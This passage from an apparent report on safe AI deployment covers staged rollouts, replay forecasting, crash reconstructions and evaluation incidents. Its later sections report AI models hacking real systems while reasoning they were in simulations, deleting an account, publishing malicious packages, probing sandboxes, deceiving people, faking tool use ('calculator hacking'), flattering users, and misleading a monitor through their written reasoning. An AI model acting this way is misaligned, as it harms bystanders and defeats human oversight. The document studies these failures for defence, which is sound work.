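An average can also hide harm to whoever comes first. Suppose the first 100 of 1,000 patients in a drug trial get a treatment that works 1% of the time, and the other 900 get one that works 80% of the time. The average success rate is 72%, only eight percentage points below the best possible. If we evaluated only the final choice of drug, we would find no loss.

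Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose using the geometric mean, found by multiplying everyone's expected results and taking the corresponding root. In the example, it is about 52%, or 28 percentage points below the best option. If every patient had a 72% chance of success instead, it would be 72%. *Nash regret*, the gap between the best option and the geometric mean, therefore gives much more weight to a bad start.

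They designed an algorithm whose Nash regret shrinks almost as fast as the best achievable average regret. So in their model, protecting early patients worsens the average outcome only slightly in the long run. But the algorithm protects only a patient's prospects before treatment. It begins by choosing drugs at random, which gives every early patient the same chance of a good one. Some still get the worst drug, and Nash regret does not count the difference between them and luckier patients.

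Arriving late can be an advantage even when everybody wants the same thing. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, give an example with two users a day and two options, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 that stays fixed for the day. The first user gets option 1, worth 1/2 on average. If it turns out to be worth at least 1/2, the second user gets it too, and otherwise gets option 2. The second user can expect:

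1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8

If the same person always comes first, that person falls behind by an average of 1/8 of a point a day, or about 46 points in a year. If the order is random, the gap grows much more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of days. If the system can influence who arrives first, it can keep the expected gap below a fixed limit indefinitely. Taking turns works here because users return and each loss is small enough for a later gain to make up for it.

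### Where the models fit real products

Bandit models fit best when a system chooses separately for each user and quickly sees the result. Navigation, online recommendations and some clinical trials work roughly like this. Ben-Porat and colleagues' model suits a navigation app, where the same people return every day and traffic on a road changes little within an hour. The model does not suit failures that kill or permanently injure someone, because the victim cannot come back another day and benefit from arriving late.

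Bandit models fit much worse when a company releases a chatbot to everyone at once. People largely select themselves by deciding when to start using the product, so the company isn't choosing users on whom to test an uncertain option. The models also assume a fixed set of options, whereas a developer who discovers a failure can create a better option. They usually don't count harm to bystanders either. A bandit algorithm that measured only how quickly and comfortably Cruise's passengers arrived would have recorded almost no loss from the crash in San Francisco.

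Most importantly, the models assume that the system observes the result of every trial. In real products, harm is recorded less often in some groups than in others, and this could concentrate harm even when the groups are equally well off. Suppose a failed trial causes a loss of 0.7 in each of two groups, but one group reports only half of its losses. The recorded loss is 0.35 for that group and 0.7 for the other, so an algorithm that minimises recorded regret will tend to experiment on the group that reports less. A rule for dividing losses fairly would fail for the same reason if it relied on these records. Developers would first have to measure harm in each group directly, for example by following up a random sample of users instead of waiting for complaints.

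## Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, developers have to decide who gets the new version first, what to measure, when to widen the release and how to reverse it.

Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft releases changes to its Office applications through four groups, which they call rings.

| Ring | Number of users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
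|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to a week | People use the feature, and no serious bug worsens measures such as crashes by more than about 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No such bug, and no drop in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature does what it should and makes nothing else worse |
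| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The gains outweigh any losses |

Within each ring, a random selection of users gets the new version and the rest serve as a control group. This often lets developers detect changes of less than 1%. Without a control group, they would have to compare results before and after a release, which reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more because results also vary with the day of the week and the season. In the two staff rings, 35% of the Office rollouts that Xia and colleagues examined showed a significant change in a measure meant to catch harm, such as the crash rate. In 79% of those rollouts, the change appeared within three days. Some of the changes may have been improvements or due to chance.

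Controls help much less with rare failures. To detect a fractional change Δ in a measure with average μ and standard deviation σ, each group needs about this many observations:

16σ² / (Δμ)²

Suppose a failure already happens once per million uses and the new version doubles its rate. The formula gives about 16 million uses in each group. A rollout to 1% of the traffic of a product with ten million daily uses would take 160 days to collect that many uses of the new version.

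Developers also need a rule for widening the release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with a day at each stage. In the paper's tests, software checked the results every hour and withdrew the feature if a measure got significantly worse. Zhao, Liu and Deb warn that no alarm may only mean the group was too small.

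A developer can often reverse a release without waiting for a repair. Uber's engineers put new code behind a switch called a feature flag, and turning the flag off returns everyone to the old version. The response lag is then only the time it takes to withdraw the new version. In the running example, withdrawing the product within an hour of the fifth recognised incident would cut the total from 190 failures to about 50, even without staging. This works only if an acceptable old version exists and going back to it stops the harm.

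### What a 1% stage catches

At 1% of traffic, a failure that happens once per million uses occurs 0.1 times a day. A 30-day stage produces about three failures, of which people recognise 0.3 on average. They have only a 26% chance of recognising even one. They need five before they act, so the product passes. At full traffic it then fails ten times a day, and the expected total is still 190 failures. Waiting at 1% for the fifth recognised incident would take about 500 days.

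The stage is far more useful against frequent failures. If the product fails once per thousand uses, people recognise the fifth incident after about half a day at 1%, and 1,400 more failures occur during the two-week lag, compared with 140,000 if everyone had received the product at once. In the table, the developer is assumed to keep the product at 1% during the repair if people recognise five incidents within 30 days, and otherwise to release it to everyone.

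| Failure rate | Expected failures if released to everyone at once | Expected failures with 30 days at 1% first |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 uses | 140,050 | 1,450 |
| One in 10,000 | 14,050 | 190 |
| One in 100,000 | 1,450 | About 1,190 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 190 | 190 |

In every row, 50 failures still occur on average before people act, so staging reduces only the harm done during the response lag. Staging helps little with the one-in-100,000 failure, which has about an 18% chance of producing five recognised incidents in the 30 days.

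Even a stage in which nobody recognises a failure is weak evidence of safety. The stage covers three million uses. If people recognise one failure in ten, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000. At full release, a rate that high would mean 100 failures a day.

### Choosing the size of each stage

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to what developers learn during the rollout. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that uses the results so far to decide how many users to include next. The developer sets a budget for total harm and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. Limiting this chance protects against bad luck as well as high average harm.

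The harm to a user is how much worse the result is than it would have been with the old version. Nobody can observe both results for the same person, so the algorithm estimates the difference from a control group. It also divides the tolerated chance of exceeding the budget among the stages, so with ten stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, each stage is allowed about 0.5%.

Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the average harm per user, a, the uncertainty about that average, s, and the variation between individual comparisons, v. Leaving out a correction for uncertainty about earlier stages, it then finds the largest number of users, m, for which:

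m × a + z × √(m²s² + mv²) ≤ remaining budget

The part before the plus sign is the expected harm, and the rest is a safety margin. For a 0.5% tolerance, z is about 2.57.

One of Li, Mao and Bojinov's simulations has a budget of 500 units of harm, 500 users available at each stage, and a developer who knows almost nothing about the new version. With their settings (a = 0, s² = 200 and v² = 20), the formula allows 13 users in the first stage. If those 13 are worse off by an average of one unit each, the full method allows about 140 in the next. The group can grow despite the evidence of harm because the developer has learned that the harm is small compared with the budget. Later groups shrink as the budget runs out.

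The method was tested on 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of several kinds of data. With a tolerance of 5%, harm exceeded the budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs when the new version's effect stayed constant, but in 18% when the new version got worse at every stage. The method is therefore less suitable for harms that build up with use, such as dependence on a chatbot, or for releases whose later users are more vulnerable than the first. It also cannot limit harm that the developer does not measure.

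Zhao and colleagues compared a similar algorithm with fixed schedules, using real data altered to make one measure about 5% worse. The algorithm detected the problem after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for the slower fixed schedule, and both exceeded the limit on harm in 12% of runs. A faster fixed schedule took 52 hours and exceeded the limit in 22% of runs. So adapting the stages to the results made the rollout faster without making it riskier, at least with these settings.

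### Checking results continuously

Developers want to check results constantly so that they can stop a bad release early, but repeated checks raise more false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations. Two standard tests, each with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 comparisons. The sequential test they developed at Netflix raised none.

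Their test compares whole distributions, not only averages. Netflix, for example, measures how long a title takes to start after a viewer presses play. For each version, the test estimates what share of titles start within one second, two seconds and every other possible time. It puts a margin of error around each of the two curves and raises an alarm if the margins stop overlapping at any point. This can reveal a change that lengthens the longest waits without changing the average.

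For a single check after n observations, with false-alarm probability α, the margin on either side of a curve is:

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

The sequential test uses a wider margin that holds at every sample size at once:

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 1,000 observations and α = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single check and 8.7 for a sequential test, which allows continuous checking. The sequential test needs about 4,000 observations to be as precise as a single check with 1,000, but it lets developers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

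In one release at Netflix, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues estimate that their earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These results depend on frequent events that software records automatically. Detection takes longer for a rarely used device, and no statistical test can quickly detect a failure that occurs once every ten days.

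### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that protects business computers from attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each of those 78 minutes.

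CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. It did not do this with the smaller, more frequent updates that help the program detect new kinds of attack. The July update was one of these, and it went to all customers at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update format that had 21 fields when the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and earlier updates, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update required a particular value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read past the end of its list. Four updates of the same type had worked since March, but none had made the program read the 21st value, so their success was no evidence that the July update was safe.

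A first group of a few hundred varied machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because it could crash any Windows computer that loaded the update with a recent version of the program. Even a first stage covering 1% of the affected machines would have limited the crashes to about 85,000.

Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Somebody had to work on each machine directly, as Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. It took until July 29 for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online. The study detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services it identified, 239 were directly relevant to patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. The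 study checked from outside whether hospital systems responded over the internet, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike now sends these updates to a small test group first and then to successively larger ones, waiting at each stage. Customers can also choose when to receive them. Any delay leaves customers unprotected against new attacks for longer, which is a real drawback in security software, but even a one-hour first stage would have prevented most of this damage.

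### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the trial didn't measure whether the update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*. It did: ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company ran automated evaluations before the release, had experts talk to the model, and compared it with the previous version in the small trial. The trial measured approval ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

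OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, and it reached everyone on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. People often like flattery, so this failure can raise approval ratings. OpenAI had also used such ratings as one of the training signals for this version, so training and testing shared a weakness, and it believes the ratings probably contributed to the problem. In the k/d + L × T estimate, the recognition probability was close to zero on the measures the company trusted most.

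Given the experts' doubts, OpenAI could have held the release at the trial stage and tested what they had noticed before exposing hundreds of millions of people to it. It could have done so without stopping every release that makes a few testers uneasy, a policy that is reasonable to oppose because testers will often dislike a harmless change of tone. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

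### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview mainly to help others prepare their defences, not to find faults in its own product. The model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Anthropic said in its April 7, 2026 announcement that only the most skilled human researchers are better at this (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said it had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

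Anthropic opened the model to launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this programme, Project Glasswing. It argued that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model without releasing it commercially, which it had never done before.

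The harm Anthropic wanted to prevent would mostly fall on cyberattack victims who had never used the model. Releasing it to a random 1% of users would have protected them poorly, since a single capable attacker in that group could harm many people outside it. Giving the model to defenders first allowed part of the response lag to pass before attackers had the same tool.

Such a head start ends when another developer releases a similar model, and it helps only those who can find and fix their weaknesses in time. Software makers outside the group depended on participants to examine their code. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations. In June 2026 it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, but gave only a restricted group access to Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the standard safety restrictions, ForkLog reported. The restricted stage became a lasting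 arrangement for the most dangerous abilities, since the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

### Who should go first

A random group, a group of volunteers and a group of experts reveal different failures and expose different people.

| First group | What it reveals well | What it tends to miss | Who is exposed |
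|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | Small changes in measured results across all kinds of user | Rare failures and harms that nobody measures | Ordinary users, including vulnerable ones |
| Volunteers | Problems that users notice and can describe | Problems of less active or less confident users | Mostly enthusiasts who chose to take part |
| Experts | Subtle problems that they know how to look for | Rare failures and unexpected uses | A few people, often employees |

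Even a large group of volunteers can mislead developers. In 2017, Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android on outside volunteers. Xia and colleagues report that most of the feedback was enthusiastic, because the new view made editing easier. But comparison with a control group showed that engagement rose only among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of the volunteers. It fell among those who only read them, and quick switches out of the default view rose by 13%. Microsoft redesigned the feature. The test caught this problem, but volunteers may include too few of the people a change harms.

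Volunteers are more willing to report problems. If they recognised half of all failures instead of a tenth, it would take ten failures instead of 50 to get five recognised incidents. At 1% of traffic, that would take about 100 days instead of 500 for a one-in-a-million failure. Experts may recognise an even larger share, but they use the product too little to encounter rare failures often. A hundred experts who each tried it 100 times a day would encounter a one-in-a-million failure about once every 100 days. Experts are most useful for failures like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which are common but easy to mistake for good performance.

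A rollout to a random group of users can test how a product affects vulnerable people because the group includes some of them. A random 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would include about 12,000 of the 1.2 million whose conversations, OpenAI estimates, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Leaving these users out would protect them during the trial, but the full release would then be the first test of how the product affects them. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem with features that developers test in a few cities and then release everywhere.

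It makes sense to release a product first to experts, then to volunteers, and only then to a random group, so that people who did not volunteer get a product with fewer faults. Whether volunteering makes it fair to expose someone to the earlier faults is a separate moral question. This order does little to protect bystanders, since a driverless car carrying only volunteers still shares the road with everyone else.

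## Simulated failures

Even a staged rollout relies on real users to run into failures. A simulated failure can teach the same lesson without a victim. There are four main kinds of simulation:

- *Replays* run a new system on records of past use.
- *Reconstructions* put a new system into a known accident to see whether it would have done better.
- *Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose, such as a sensor or a network connection, to see how the system copes.
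- *Drills* rehearse the response to a failure, such as noticing it, withdrawing the product or installing a fix.

Replays, reconstructions and injected faults can supply the k recognised failures that people need before they act. Drills mainly shorten the response lag, T.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI tests new models on real conversations that people had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

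1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The team adds any new kind to its list, settles how to grade each kind and counts how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
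5. After the release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

Developers usually choose test questions because they are difficult or dangerous, so the results don't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations contains common and unusual requests in roughly the same proportions as ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and had another model do the grading. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may be less accurate for those uses.

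The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The team compared them with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every version had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

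Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The actual rates ranged from about one to more than 200 per 100,000 replies, and with a range that wide, forecasts can achieve a high correlation just by separating common problems from rare ones.

A harder test is whether replays do better than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the results, replays had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories: eight of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the other nine. Replays therefore seem most useful where a new version behaves differently from the old one, but developers cannot know in advance where that will be.

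The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that an audit of replays would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and of a fairly common failure. The case also shows that replays can reveal a failure and still badly underestimate its frequency.

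Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up differed from the real product, not because users' requests had changed. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They say they have since corrected what they think was the main difference.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in about 64% of comparisons, only a little better than chance.

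### What a million replays can find

By the same calculation as for the rule of three, a failure that occurs once per million uses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in one million replays, and a failure that occurs once per ten million uses has about a 10% chance.

The table applies this to the product with ten million uses a day. This assumes that the developer fixes the fault before release if at least one failure in the replays is recognised. If none is recognised, the product goes to everyone, with the same reporting and repair times as before.

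| Failure rate | Expected failures without replays | After a million replays, if auditors recognise every failure | After a million replays, if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 uses | 14,050 | About 0 | About 1 |
| One in 100,000 | 1,450 | About 0 | About 530 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 190 | 70 | 172 |
| One in 10,000,000 | 64 | 58 | 63 |

For the one-in-a-million failure, a million replays prevent almost two-thirds of the expected harm if the audit is perfect, but less than a tenth if it misses nine failures in ten. Raising the audit's detection rate tenfold therefore helps as much as running ten times as many replays. A staged rollout to 1% of users would take ten days to cover a million uses, and any failures in that time would affect real people.

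The team's check for new problems could detect only those much more common than one in a million. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the check would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, this rules out new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. In a product with ten million uses a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 290 times a day.

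Replays also cannot reveal a failure that past requests do not trigger. If a new model can control a computer and the old one could not, the old conversations will include few requests to do so. The method generates only the next reply, so it does not show where a long conversation with the new model would have led. The first version of a new kind of product has no past conversations to replay, so its developers must borrow records from something similar or invent them.

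### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A developer can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure that never occurred in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a safe answer in a test might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls the chance of a dangerous answer the question's *elicitation probability*.

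Most of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. As a developer tests more questions, the highest value found tends to rise in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. For large n, the relationship is approximately:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

The constants c and b depend on the model and the behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest values in a small test and extend the curve to larger numbers of questions.

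Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in questions. If this pattern continues, one question in 10,000 will have a probability above 1% (10⁻²), and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 10% (10⁻¹). A test of 1,000 questions would probably produce no dangerous answers, but measuring their elicitation probabilities would still give warning of the higher probabilities expected among more questions.

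One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Those large errors involved very small probabilities. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

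For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled many answers to each question and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would break this assumption. In the experiments, the method extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test questions to ten million daily uses would require a factor of 10,000. A developer also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate the risk of a known failure mode but cannot discover a new one.

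### Reconstructed crashes

Fatal car crashes are so rare that a company might have to drive more than ten billion miles to show statistically that its driverless cars prevent them. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used past crashes instead. The researchers, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was offering rides. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

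In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to react to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe, and left three unchanged. In all three, another car hit Waymo's from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one of the successes, in which the software had a green light but slowed down because it predicted that a speeding car would run a red light.

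These results compare the software with drivers who had all been in fatal crashes, so many ordinary drivers might also have done better. A later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used a more demanding comparison. It tested the software against a computer model of a sober driver who, unlike real drivers, never looks away from the danger. In 16 situations from the same city, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%. The software had the lower injury risk in every case, but its advantage was much smaller than the first study might suggest.

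Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in the 2021 study. They simulated only one version of most crashes, mainly from police records, and left out most of the surrounding traffic. The software only narrowly avoided some crashes, so a small change in speed or position might have reversed the result. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly notes that when a safety driver takes over, simulating the event without the takeover shows what could have happened, not exactly what would have.

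A more basic problem is that crashes by human drivers show how humans fail. To avoid all 52 crashes in the role of the driver at fault, the software mostly had to obey the rules of the road, so the result is little evidence about mistakes that only software would make. A simulation that ended at impact would have missed the Cruise car's attempt to pull over after its crash.

Waymo also tests its software in a wider range of situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers design dangerous situations based on human crashes, near-crashes, the company's own driving and expert knowledge. They stage some on a test track and simulate the rest. They do not weight the situations by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate. Waymo tests for broken sensors separately.

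### How realistic a simulation has to be

A language model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones. On three measures of whether the model could detect a test or was reasoning about one, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

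Simulations are harder to make realistic when a model can use tools. An AI agent might read files, change a program and send a request to a website, and each result affects what it does next. Developers usually can't recreate everything the agent would find in real use. If they give it access to live systems instead, its failures might do real harm.

OpenAI has tried using a second language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own staff and gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the simulator had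 it. That is a large improvement, but the team had spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator to fool the third model, and the sessions all came from one company.

### Tests that did real harm

In 2026, Anthropic found that some cyberattacks it had meant to simulate had been real. To measure how dangerous its models' hacking skills are, the company regularly asks them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The models ran these tests without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

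Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began checking its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

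By September, Anthropic had found another case, from January, bringing the total to four incidents and seven runs. In one incident, a model mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a stolen login to get into a security company's database. A third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The fourth had tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command to stop did not work.

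Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that it was not, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

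Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and it has since added monitors that stop a run when a model reaches the internet unexpectedly.

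Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In both cases, the victims were bystanders who had not agreed to take part in safety research. A test that affects real systems can itself cause an incident, so its designers have to weigh that risk against what the test could teach them.

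### Causing faults on purpose

Anthropic then designed new tests around deliberate versions of the accidental faults. A model receives a hacking task with a fault that makes it impossible to complete within the rules. The tests run on a simulated internet, where breaking the rules would do no harm, and show whether the model gives up or attacks something it shouldn't.

Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, such as planting harmful software or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%. In other tests, the models could finish ordinary programming work only by probing or breaking out of their restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic now routinely runs these tests before release and also uses impossible tasks to train models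 to stop.

These percentages come from tests in which an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often the models would do harm in real use. Nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. To estimate L, the number of failures a day, a developer would need to know how often such tasks occur as well as how the model reacts to them. If one task in 100,000 were impossible in this way and a model did harm in 31% of them, a product with ten million uses a day would fail 31 times a day.

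The comparison between models is also uncertain. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The newer models may behave better in real situations too, or only in tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

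Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with other models, much as Waymo did with crashes. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the harmful package, Mythos 5 stopped in about 23% of repeats, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at a similar point in another incident, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. Each replay covered a single step and started from another model's decisions, so it does not show whether the newer models would have got into the same situation.

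### Rehearsing the response

A drill can show that a defence does not work before anyone depends on it, as a simulator test of the FAA's 737 MAX order might have done. In the running example, a 50% chance of a useless fix raised the expected total to 380 failures. If the developer could test each fix by replaying the recorded failures and immediately discard useless fixes, the total would return to about 190.

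Anthropic gave the records of its incidents to a monitor, an AI system that reviews what a model has done, to check whether it would have raised an alarm. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss a different incident, in which the main clue was the model's own admission of harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The company built them after discovering the first incidents, so they still need testing on failures that their designers have not seen.

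Testing the monitor is not enough, because someone also has to act on its alarms. Adam Raine's parents allege that nobody at OpenAI did. A developer can test this step by planting a false alarm and timing how long a person takes to respond.

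## Synthetic incidents

A developer who has seen a failure once can have a language model write a thousand similar examples and train a defence on all of them, but this still needs a real failure to start from. A developer can also invent examples of failures that nobody has seen yet, and training on those could in principle prevent even the first harm.

### Multiplying a real incident

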